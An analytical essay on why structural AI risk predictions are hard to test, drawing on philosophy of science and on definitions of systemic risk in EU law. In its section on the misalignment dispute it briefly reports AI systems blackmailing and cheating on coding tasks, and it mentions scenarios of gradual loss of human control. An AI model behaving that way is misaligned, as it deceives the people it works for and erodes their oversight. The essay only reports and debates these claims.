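# Why structural AI risk predictions are hard to confirm or refute

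## What does a structural AI risk prediction claim?

Structural risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes harm by changing the incentives or surroundings in which people make decisions, even when nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. Climate change follows a similar pattern. Engines that burn fossil fuels mostly work as designed, and few of their owners mean harm, yet together the engines warm the planet. A structural prediction is a claim that AI will make some harm more likely, or larger, by changing people's incentives or surroundings. People have made such predictions about nuclear war, monopoly, unemployment and the loss of privacy.

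The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's (2019) Lawfare article *Thinking About Risks From AI*, which objected to the common habit of sorting the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as faking a video of a politician or guiding a drone carrying explosives. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Analysts who use these categories look at the last step before the harm, so their remedies concern the culprit or the faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to look further back, at whatever made that last step likely.

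They compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking how the slope got so steep may be more useful than asking which event set the snow moving. Whittlestone explains in a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, that many different people might set the avalanche off, so preventing it would mean stopping every one of them. The same post treats structure as a perspective that anyone can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. A structural prediction is narrower because it commits its author to a particular cause and harm.

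### Two directions, and a chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish how existing structures affect AI from how AI affects structures. Their main example of structures affecting AI is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. A military example comes from Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said the United States would probably pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed.

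Most structural predictions run in the other direction, from AI to structure. The 2019 article has five examples, and they share a form: an AI capability changes incentives, the new incentives change decisions, and the decisions lead to harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the nuclear case at some length and give the three economic and social ones only a clause each. With the missing links filled in, the chains look like this:

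| Prediction | AI capability | Changed incentive | Changed decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability | Better tracking of missiles, submarines and command systems | A state that fears for its weapons gains by acting early | Pre-emptive escalation in a crisis | Nuclear war |
| Cyber conflict | Attack improves more than defence | Waiting becomes more dangerous | States break into rivals' networks in advance and escalate quickly | Wider conflict |
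| Monopoly | Larger firms get more out of AI | Growth pays big firms better than small ones | Big firms expand and small ones sell or close | Less competition |
| Labour displacement | Machines do more kinds of work | Capital becomes more attractive than staff | Firms hire fewer people | Lost jobs and income |
| Privacy erosion | Data become easier to collect, distribute and sell | Surveillance pays better | Firms and states gather more data | Loss of privacy |

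Each arrow in such a chain is a separate claim. In the nuclear example, deterrence depends on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. The first arrow is the claim that better tracking would make governments fear for those forces. This could be true even if the tracking technology turned out to be poor, because the claim is only about fear. The next is that frightened governments would escalate early, although leaders under pressure sometimes hold back. The last is that early escalation would lead to nuclear war rather than a crisis resolved by talks.

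Evidence for one arrow does not carry over to the next. Proof that AI can find submarines, for example, would be very little evidence of how a president would behave in a crisis. Uncertainty also compounds along the chain. Someone who gives each of the three arrows a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and even that assumes the capability arrives. The harm might still happen by another route, but not for the reason the structural prediction gives.

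Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that AI could raise the risk of a nuclear war of this kind even if no AI systems were used in the fighting. If they are right, an investigator who looked only at the war itself would find no evidence that AI contributed to it.

### Two worlds nobody can visit

A counterfactual here means what would have happened without the AI in question, all else equal. The word can also cover any statement about how things would have gone had something been different, and the central idea of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article is a counterfactual in this looser sense. They assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, includes a similar test in its definition of structural harms. Under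 that definition, the harms arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent them.

So a structural prediction is correct only if removing any single agent would hardly change the risk, while removing the AI would reduce it. In the avalanche example, the equivalent tests are removing one skier and, separately, flattening the slope.

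A structural claim can fail on either comparison. If stopping one reckless company would have averted the harm, the older terms describe it well enough, as someone's fault or an accident. If the harm would have happened without AI, the incentives may still have caused it, but AI did not. The first comparison is hard to settle even when investigators know exactly what happened, as they do with the Uber crash. They still can't tell whether other engineers, under the same market pressure and the same new boss, would have switched off the brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the pressure raised the danger, but they also allow that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped. The question is therefore one of degree, and nobody can rerun 2018 with a different team to answer it.

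### How strong is the claim?

People can also assert the same chain with very different force. The monopoly prediction, for example, might take any of these forms (the date and the figure are invented):

1. AI could make markets more concentrated.
2. AI tends to make markets more concentrated.
3. By 2035, AI will have made markets more concentrated than they would otherwise have been.
4. By 2035, AI will have added ten percentage points to the market share of the four largest firms in a typical industry.

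Almost the only way to refute a "could" claim is to prove that one of its causal steps is impossible. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments*, an article on contests that score people's predictions, that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Two people can therefore agree that AI might concentrate markets but disagree widely about how likely that is. Most of the 2019 examples are "could" claims.

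A "tends to" claim is stronger, because it implies a pattern across many cases. One industry that stayed competitive would not refute it, but fifty might. However, the claim usually carries an "all else equal" condition, stated or implied. As Tetlock and colleagues observe, all else is never equal outside the laboratory, so a defender can always blame a failed prediction on some other change.

Adding a date also makes a prediction easier to refute. Forecasters whose predictions have not come true often reply that the event will still happen eventually, and a deadline makes that reply much harder to give. Adding a size makes refutation easier still, because a rise of two points would satisfy the dated version above but not a version that specified a rise of ten points.

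The easiest forecasts to check are about raw outcomes, such as "the four largest firms will hold 60% of sales by 2035", which anyone with the sales figures can settle. But that forecast could come true because of mergers or cheap credit, with AI playing no part. Structural predictions are about AI's contribution, as are the claims in the list that give a date and a size, so sales figures alone cannot settle them.

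### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the structural perspective with a non-AI example. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and states acting largely in self-defence ended up fighting.

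The historian A. J. P. Taylor made the boldest version of the argument, that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick explains the mechanism in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives. Plans to move millions of conscripts depended on the railways, and no general staff could improvise a new plan at the last minute. A government that stopped halfway risked chaos and losing an opportunity that might not return.

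The first link in this chain is well established. European track mileage tripled between 1870 and 1914, to 180,000 miles, and the record for a double line rose from 12 trains a day in the Franco-Prussian War to 60. The causal connections between the links are disputed. On the usual account, Germany planned to defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, could bring up its full army, so every day of Russian preparation increased the pressure on Germany to act. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects most of this. He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. In his view, they had no such blueprint for a quick victory, did not lose control of events and did not attack for fear that their enemies would move first.

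Other accounts emphasize different causes. Van Evera (1984) stresses Europeans' mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage, when railways in fact helped defenders. Derrick mentions that the alliances may have caused the war and that the railways may have been only a catalyst.

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg considers the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that would normally have ended in agreement. He calls the argument powerful and largely correct, but objects that governments had begun to look for a settlement only because the military measures made war seem real. Without those measures, the late rush to negotiate in July 1914 probably wouldn't have happened either, so it is quite unclear what would have happened instead.

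Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, expects scholars to disagree forever about the origins of the First World War, apart from some passing periods of consensus. He quotes a reviewer who complained in 1929 that four fair-minded men had used the same materials and failed to agree. Scholars have plenty of documents, but they cannot observe a 1914 without the railways to see whether war would still have broken out.

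Structural claims are harder to test for a single war than for labour displacement, the prediction economists have studied most, because economists can compare thousands of firms or occupations that adopted AI at different speeds. The railway dispute is more relevant to predictions about rare events, such as nuclear escalation, where there may be only one case to study or none.

### Terms for weighing the evidence

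Attribution means working out how much of an observed outcome is due to AI and how much to other causes. Climate scientists face the same task, and their definitions transfer well. In the IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter by the United Nations' climate science panel, an observed impact is the difference between the actual state of a system and its state in the absence of climate change. For AI this becomes:

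impact of AI = observed outcome − outcome without AI

Suppose the four largest firms in an industry held 40% of sales before AI arrived and hold 46% now. The baseline is the level or trend against which we measure the change. Against the old level, the share rose six points. But if cheap credit and mergers would have raised it to 44% anyway, AI added only two points. If they would have raised it to 50%, AI lowered the share by four points, even though the share still rose from 40%. Credit and mergers are confounders, which are other causes that move together with AI use, so people can mistake their effects for AI's.

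The second term of the subtraction is always an estimate, because nobody can observe it. The subtraction also means that a real impact can produce no visible change. In an IPCC example, climate change makes floods less dangerous while more people move onto the flood plain, so the damage stays the same. Similarly, AI could be pushing an industry towards monopoly while tougher competition policy holds it back. So a flat trend does not refute a structural prediction, though it hardly supports one either.

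A falsification condition is an observation, stated in advance, that would count against a prediction. For example, a prediction that AI will make industries more concentrated would be weakened if industries that adopt AI heavily are no more concentrated by 2035 than similar industries that do not. Stating the condition in advance matters because someone who has already seen the data can nearly always interpret them to fit the prediction.

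Few observations will settle such a claim, but the likelihood ratio measures how much each one should change our confidence in it. NIST's *likelihood ratio* entry, in a lexicon for forensic scientists, defines it as the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis that excludes the first. Suppose that concentration has an 80% chance of rising over five years if AI is pushing markets towards monopoly, and a 60% chance if it is not, because other factors also push concentration up. A rise then has a likelihood ratio of 80/60, or about 1.3, and someone who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand should now give it 25%. If concentration does not rise, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5, and the same person should drop to about 11%. If the claim is only that AI "could" push markets towards monopoly, the two probabilities are nearly equal whatever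 happens, so the ratio stays close to 1 and no observation should change anyone's confidence much.

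## Did the early writing say what would prove it wrong?

The people who introduced structural risk wrote at length about how AI might do harm, but said very little about what we should expect to see if they were wrong. They did make a few claims that evidence could count against, including one with a date and a number.

### What the texts commit to

Zwetsloot and Dafoe hedge almost all their claims. They write that AI "might" make second-strike forces insecure and that stronger cyberattacks "could" add to the pressure to strike first, and they attach an "if" to monopoly, job losses and lost privacy. They concede that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen" and that the effects of technological change are very hard to predict. They give no date, size or baseline for any of the harms. One of their rare confident statements, that AI will become more important in cyber operations,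 is about use rather than harm.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda of about fifty pages, had covered many of the same harms less than six months earlier. Most of the agenda consists of questions, and much of the rest is hedged with "could" and "plausibly". But Dafoe is bolder about the economy. He writes that AI "seems very likely" to increase inequality between people and that it "will" displace middle-class jobs. He also thinks it is likely to speed up the fall in labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

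These are real predictions, but they don't say when the changes will happen or how large they will be. The only baseline is that labour's share was already falling. Dafoe sensibly allows for one rival explanation when he writes that AI seems to be creating dominant "superstar" firms, or is at least associated with them. We would see the same association whether AI made firms big or big firms bought more AI.

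In a footnote, Dafoe quotes Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who suspected in 2017 that a third of men aged 25 to 54 might not be working by mid-century if current trends continued. Anyone with employment statistics can check this in 2050, but it is a poor test of AI's effect on employment. Summers was extending an existing trend, and he stressed that self-driving vehicles had not yet replaced a single driver, so his figure is closer to a baseline than to an estimate of what AI would do. If only a fifth of these men are not working in 2050, his extrapolation will have been wrong, but AI may still have put some of them out of work.

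Dafoe comes closest to stating a falsification condition when he discusses whether competition will lead developers to neglect safety. On one hopeful view, a few accidents will bring lawsuits, consumer pressure and regulation that correct the incentives. On the pessimistic view, the desire for profit and power will outweigh caution. Dafoe thinks the pessimists are most likely to be right if reckless development gives no warning through accidents that people can recover from and learn from. A run of survivable accidents followed by real reform would therefore count against the pessimistic view.

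The table below sets out the main claims in both texts.

| Claim | Published | Deadline | Size | Baseline | Rival explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "might" undermine nuclear deterrence | 2019 | None | None | None | None | Not stated |
| Monopoly, job losses and lost privacy, each with an "if" | 2019 | None | None | None | None | Not stated |
| AI "very likely" increases inequality | 2018 | None | None | None | None | Not stated |
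| AI speeds the fall in labour's share of income | 2018 | None | None | The existing fall | AI and superstar firms may merely go together | Not stated |
| A third of men aged 25 to 54 not working (Summers) | 2018 | 2050 | One third | The existing trend | The existing trend | Implied by the figure |
| Competition defeats caution about safety | 2018 | None | None | None | Three more hopeful views | In part: survivable accidents that lead to reform |

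Dafoe would prefer to test explicit theories that make many comparable predictions, so that even a failure would provide "hard evidence of our ignorance". He complains that AI experts instead make occasional ad hoc predictions, turn out right or wrong by amounts nobody measures, and then perhaps adjust their views informally.

In an appendix, Dafoe lists standards for choosing what to forecast. A target should be so clear that no judge later asks what the forecaster meant. It should be uncertain in the near term, because people learn little when an event that everyone put below 1% fails to happen. It should also closely track the event that matters. If E is that event and Y is the target, Dafoe wants P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both to be close to 1. If both were 95%, observing Y would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19, in favor of E. In the earlier monopoly example, a rise in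 concentration had a ratio of only about 1.3.

But Dafoe wrote these standards for forecasts of AI progress, and his own claim about inequality does not meet them. Anyone judging the claim would need to know whether he meant income or wealth, in which countries, and by when.

Two other well-known arguments are of the same kind. Whittlestone cites the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) as a story in which competent, well-meaning people gradually hand control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise stay competitive. Whittlestone also treats Andrew Critch's idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process" as essentially the same as the avalanche.

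Both ideas are hard to test, however firmly they are stated. A gradual handover has no particular day on which it clearly fails to happen. If the harm does not depend on any one agent, one company's good behaviour is hardly evidence against it. Another company could take its place, so the evidence would have to come from whole industries.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

Critics of AI risk arguments often call them unfalsifiable. Applied to structural risk, the charge might go like this:

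1. A claim about the world deserves confidence only if some possible observation would count against it.
2. Structural claims are so hedged that nothing would count against them.
3. Even the firmer ones depend on many other assumptions, so a defender can always blame one of those.
4. Defenders do in fact patch their theory whenever the evidence goes against it.

Conclusion: nobody should put much confidence in structural predictions.

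*Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) is Karl Popper's classic defence of testability. Popper admired Einstein's risky prediction that starlight passing near the Sun would bend by a particular amount, which astronomers could check during the eclipse of 1919. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who tries to drown a child and a man who dies trying to save one. The claim that "AI could concentrate markets" is more like Adler's theory than Einstein's, because it is consistent with both a market that concentrates and one that does not.

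But Popper thought untestable ideas could still be true and valuable, and that some, such as ancient atomism, grew into science once people found ways to test them. So his argument shows at most that the hedged claims are untested. They are also more likely to be true than the bold ones, because they commit their authors to less. "AI could concentrate markets" is a safer claim than "AI will add ten points to the market share of the top four firms by 2035", but being confident in such a vague claim is not much use to someone who has to decide what to do.

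Evidence could count against some structural predictions, including Dafoe's remarks about the economy, but not against most of the 2019 article. If workers' share of income recovered in the industries that used AI most and kept falling elsewhere, that would be evidence against his remarks. A claim that something "could" happen can also be refuted by proving it impossible. For example, if physicists showed that no amount of data processing can find a submarine at depth, that would rule out one route to nuclear instability. Such proofs are rare, though, and it is hard to imagine one about monopoly.

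Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own, only together with assumptions about their instruments and much else. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

The monopoly prediction is hard to refute. The claim that AI favours big firms implies that concentration will rise in a particular industry only if we assume that the big firms made serious use of AI, that cheap models did not help small firms just as much, and that competition authorities did not step in. If concentration does not rise, the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result alone does not show which.

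How much this protects the prediction depends on how sure we are of the assumptions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and thinks concentration is certain to rise if the claim and all three assumptions are true, but otherwise has a 30% chance of rising. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of being true, there is about a 51% chance that all three are true, and a failure to rise should lower their confidence in the claim from 50% to about 33%. If they have checked the assumptions and are 98% sure of each, the same failure should lower it to about 6%. People can therefore reduce Duhem's problem by checking the assumptions separately.

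Changing an assumption to save a theory can be legitimate. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where this planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting of it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit without it.

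Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that a change made to rescue a theory counts as progress when it predicts something new that turns out to be true, and that a research programme degenerates when its defenders only explain away failures. Suppose market concentration does not rise, and a defender of the monopoly prediction replies that cheap models reached small firms too. By Lakatos's standard, this reply is an evasion unless the defender also predicts that concentration rose wherever small firms could not get such models, and the data show that it did.

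The early writers on structural AI risk made few predictions that could fail. It is fairer to criticize them for this than for evasion, which would be hard to show with so few predictions to test.

### "We were not forecasting"

Dafoe could reply that his agenda was a list of questions. He warns in its preface that a focus on extreme risks does not necessarily imply that they are probable. In a set of slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, he lists the assumption that it does as a common misunderstanding.

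This is a good reply to anyone who accuses Dafoe of a failed forecast, since nobody can refute a question. But readers who accept it can't then cite the agenda as evidence that the harms are likely. It also doesn't cover the passages where Dafoe does forecast, because "very likely" is a claim about probability regardless of what the preface says.

Another response is Whittlestone's view that structure is a perspective, which can be useful or useless but not false. It therefore makes no sense to ask what would prove it wrong. The post accepts the unwelcome consequence that it also makes no sense to ask what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural, because people can look at any risk structurally. They can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, or how much changing them would help compared with other measures.

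Those questions have answers, so experience can at least show whether the structural perspective is useful. If regulators who changed developers' incentives prevented no more accidents than regulators who demanded better engineering, there would be little reason to use it.

However, even if structure is a perspective, the claims people make when they adopt it can still be false. The same post includes the example that AI increases returns to scale, perhaps by making coordination within companies easier, and so leads to more monopolistic markets. This causal claim could be false, because AI might help small firms coordinate with one another just as much as it helps the departments of a big one.

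The perspective is also so flexible that finding a case it fits is only weak evidence for it. Someone looking for incentives behind an accident will nearly always find some, whether or not they caused it. One of the post's co-authors later wrote in the comments that its distinctions mostly introduce unnecessary or confusing abstraction, and that when things go wrong, the cause is often a complicated mixture of ill intent, incompetence and incentives.

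### The dispute over misalignment

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for making claims that can't be falsified. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their paper is about misalignment, the prospect that AI systems will have goals nobody intended and kill everyone in pursuing them. It does not discuss structural risk, but parts of the argument apply to it.

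Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but none about the weaker systems that come first. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of treating all new evidence as something their theory had already allowed for, which is Lakatos's complaint about degenerating research programmes. They compare the fear that friendly chatbots have hidden murderous goals to the fear that a colleague who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

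Barnett and colleagues' claim that the theory is unfalsifiable is in some tension with the evidence they bring against it. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "would most naturally predict" that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. They also say that the six kinds of bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, fit human motives better than alien ones. If these observations count against the theory, it is not strictly unfalsifiable. Their case would be stronger if they said that the theory is too vague for any one observation to count much against it.

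Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable. If so, its absence today proves little. One reader also wanted critics to answer the best case for doom, not just one book. Another replied that improving an argument too much turns it into a different one, which the original authors might reject.

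The appeal to future capabilities works less well for structural risk, because most structural claims describe pressures that should build up gradually. If AI increases returns to scale, it should do so at least slightly with the systems that firms already use, and more in the industries that use them most. Some structural claims apply only after a threshold, such as Dafoe's remark that labour's share should become "ever smaller" with human-level AI.

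The same forum discussion shows why it is hard to bet on doom. Someone who expects either extinction or limitless abundance gains nothing from winning money afterwards, so the sceptic has to pay first and hope for repayment. One sceptic calculated that such a bet, running to the mid-2030s, would have to return about 2.56 times the stake. Shares that grew by 7.5% a year for nine years would return 1.92 times, and the sceptic divided this by 0.75 to allow for a one-in-four chance of never getting paid. The winner of a bet on market concentration or employment could still spend the money, so nobody would have to pay in advance. People who make structural predictions therefore have less excuse for not naming the terms of a bet.

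### Sceptics owe conditions too

Whether a prediction can be falsified always depends on which rival prediction it is compared with. If two people expect to see the same things until 2035, nothing that happens before then can favor one view over the other, and neither person can fairly call only the other's view unfalsifiable. People who expect AI to bring slow, manageable change should therefore also say what would change their minds.

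The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and presents its thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

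The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), repeats two fairly specific predictions from the original paper. They are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests that score people and machines on the same questions can test the forecasting claim, which makes it easier to check than most of the early structural claims.

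But "meaningfully" has no number attached, and the human side may be a team with "simple automated tools". How simple the tools have to be matters, because a team that could copy the AI's answers would never lose to it by much.

The general thesis is much harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim". They say that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough more sceptical. Their position is consistent, since they predict slow effects, not slow technical progress, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can count against the thesis.

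Asked what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. They decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and they emphasize that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one their opponents predict. That may well be true, but it gives them a ready explanation if their own prediction fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor give one condition in a footnote. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. Yet elsewhere in the guide they say their framework holds even in that case, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. Readers can reconcile the two statements by treating self-improvement as a sign that the thesis may be wrong rather than as proof that it is. But they do not say how large or fast the effects on society would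 have to be before they gave up the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument for caution about social predictions in general. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his technical predictions eerily accurate but say his predictions about social effects did not even get the direction right overall, and Kokotajlo conceded this. He is only one forecaster, but his record fits the idea that later steps in a structural chain are harder to predict than the first. It should also lower confidence in forecasts of slow and gradual effects, since those are social predictions too.

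Narayanan and Kapoor even make a structural claim of their own, one that involves no misuse or malfunction. They write that in fields such as legal services and scientific research, competition is so strong that productivity gains from AI feed arms races and do not end up benefiting society. They state this as a fact about the present, without "could" or "might", but they do not give the size of the effect or a baseline.

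## Have the key terms kept the same meaning?

Even a prediction with a date and a number is hard to score if its key words have changed meaning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) discusses how Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Suppose someone had predicted in 2019 that AI would cause structural harm by 2026. Whether the Grok case counts as structural harm depends on whose definition is used by whoever scores the prediction.

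### From a perspective to a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structure" from social science, where it contrasts with the "agency" of individuals. They treated it as a perspective, so an analyst can ask what pressures led to Grok's images but not whether the harm was structural. As a result, nobody can score the prediction.

The usage began to change within months. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, called for a "structural" approach to "systemic risks", which they said come from neither accidents nor malicious use. They imagine an AI platform that correctly forecasts a 20% fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop. Growers might hoard maize, prices might soar, and a powerful country with failing soil might seize a weaker neighbour's farmland. Their definition fits the maize case but excludes the Uber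 crash, which was an accident.

Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, who wrote the forum post on structural risk together, later warned that anyone who turned structure into a category should say so, and that the category would have vague boundaries. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, did turn it into a "distinct category". The revised text of 2025 defines structural risks as dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI, "including reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". Kilian sorts them into three groups:

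- **Antecedent structural causes** are existing pressures or norms that make an AI hazard more likely, such as a race that leads a company to release a model before testing it properly.
- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology, such as social media algorithms that push users towards extreme content.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** run both ways, as when distrust between armies leads to more autonomous weapons, which create more distrust.

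Kilian admits that sorting risks like this is a chicken-and-egg problem, and some placements are surprising. The gradual loss of human choice as organisations adopt AI appears under structural causes, although it is just as much an effect of AI on society. Using AI to design a bioweapon is listed as a system cause, although most people would call it misuse. Kilian also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. A category this wide would almost certainly include the Grok case and nearly anything else that went wrong, so a prediction of structural harm in this sense could hardly be wrong.

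The emphasis also shifted between versions of Kilian's paper. In the June 2024 abstract, Kilian warned that AI could reshape power, trust and incentives. The 2025 abstract omits incentives and adds the erosion of "decision-making agency". A study of how much people defer to chatbots would therefore bear more directly on the later abstract than the earlier one.

Shah and colleagues' narrower category leaves out the Grok case, because one company could probably have prevented the images by itself.

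### Where negligence belongs

Negligence is hard to classify under any of these schemes. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that the usual split has no proper place for it. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulators stop them, because much of the harm falls on other people. Calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests they meant to do harm. In Krueger's view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are just selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger therefore thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

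Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted to keep a word for catastrophes that developers did not intend, because newcomers often assume the danger comes from villains. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, if two countries' AI systems wiped out humanity in the crossfire of a war, each might have been doing what its own generals wanted.

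A disaster caused by one reckless company could confirm a structural prediction if "structural" is used in Krueger's sense, but not if it is used in Shah and colleagues' sense.

### Systemic risk in European law

Many people now use "systemic" for much the same idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists "systemic risks", which come from widespread deployment across society and the economy, alongside misuse and malfunctions. The word has a narrower meaning in finance. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2010 EU regulation that defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with the potential for "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". A bank's collapse is systemic in this sense only if it threatens the wider financial system.

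The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Services Act, gives a list instead of a definition. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks "stemming from the design or functioning of their service" or from how people use it. The list, which Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reproduces in full, has four parts:

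- "the dissemination of illegal content through their services"
- "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", including privacy and data protection
- such effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security"
- such effects "in relation to gender-based violence, the protection of public health and minors", as well as "serious negative consequences" for people's physical and mental well-being.

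Grok's images fit this list easily. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* does define systemic risk, but only for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and it sets three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either "due to their reach" or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of the following: "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
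- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Under the AI Act, high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold changes over time, because an older model can lose its systemic status when better ones come out, even if people use it as much and in the same ways as before. They also point out that less advanced image models can make fake nudes. The risk in the Grok case may therefore not be "specific" to the most advanced models. If it isn't, the AI Act would leave out a harm that the Digital Services Act covers.

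The financial definition covers the 2019 examples only if they disrupt the financial system. The table applies the other two definitions literally, though a court might read them differently.

| 2019 example | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear instability | Out, since tracking missiles is not a platform service | Out if the cause is a specialised tracking system |
| Cyber conflict | Out, unless it involves a very large platform | In, where the best models make attacks markedly easier |
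| Monopoly | Not on the list | Arguable, since older models might have the same effect |
| Labour displacement | Not on the list | Arguable, for the same reason |
| Privacy erosion | In, for very large platforms | In, if the best models make it markedly worse |
| Uber crash | Out | Out, since the car did not use a general-purpose model |

The same definition of systemic risk can produce different lists of risks. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopted the AI Act's definition, reviewed 86 documents and found 13 categories, including economic disruption, concentration of power and warfare. It recorded the risks other writers had described without judging their plausibility. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, specifies only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence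 and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to consider other kinds of risk, but the Code's four don't include mass unemployment, which is on the taxonomy's list.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The growing number of such models does not prove that AI has become a systemic danger, because the threshold measures computing power rather than harm.

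### Which AI?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined AI broadly, as machines capable of "sophisticated information processing". Their list of applications included language processing, face recognition, image analysis, self-driving cars and recommendation engines. Their nuclear example depends on tracking weapons. Most of the evidence since 2022 concerns language models that write, code and hold conversations.

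Language models fit the 2019 definition, so it is fair to count them. Their value as evidence for or against an older prediction depends on the prediction's mechanism. A study of chatbots provides almost no evidence about whether machines can find submarines. For labour displacement, which requires machines that do more kinds of work, language models are probably a better test than face recognition. Their value is less clear for predictions about monopoly, because almost any firm can rent a language model, while small firms cannot easily buy the equivalent of a recommendation engine that a big rival has trained on its own customers' data.

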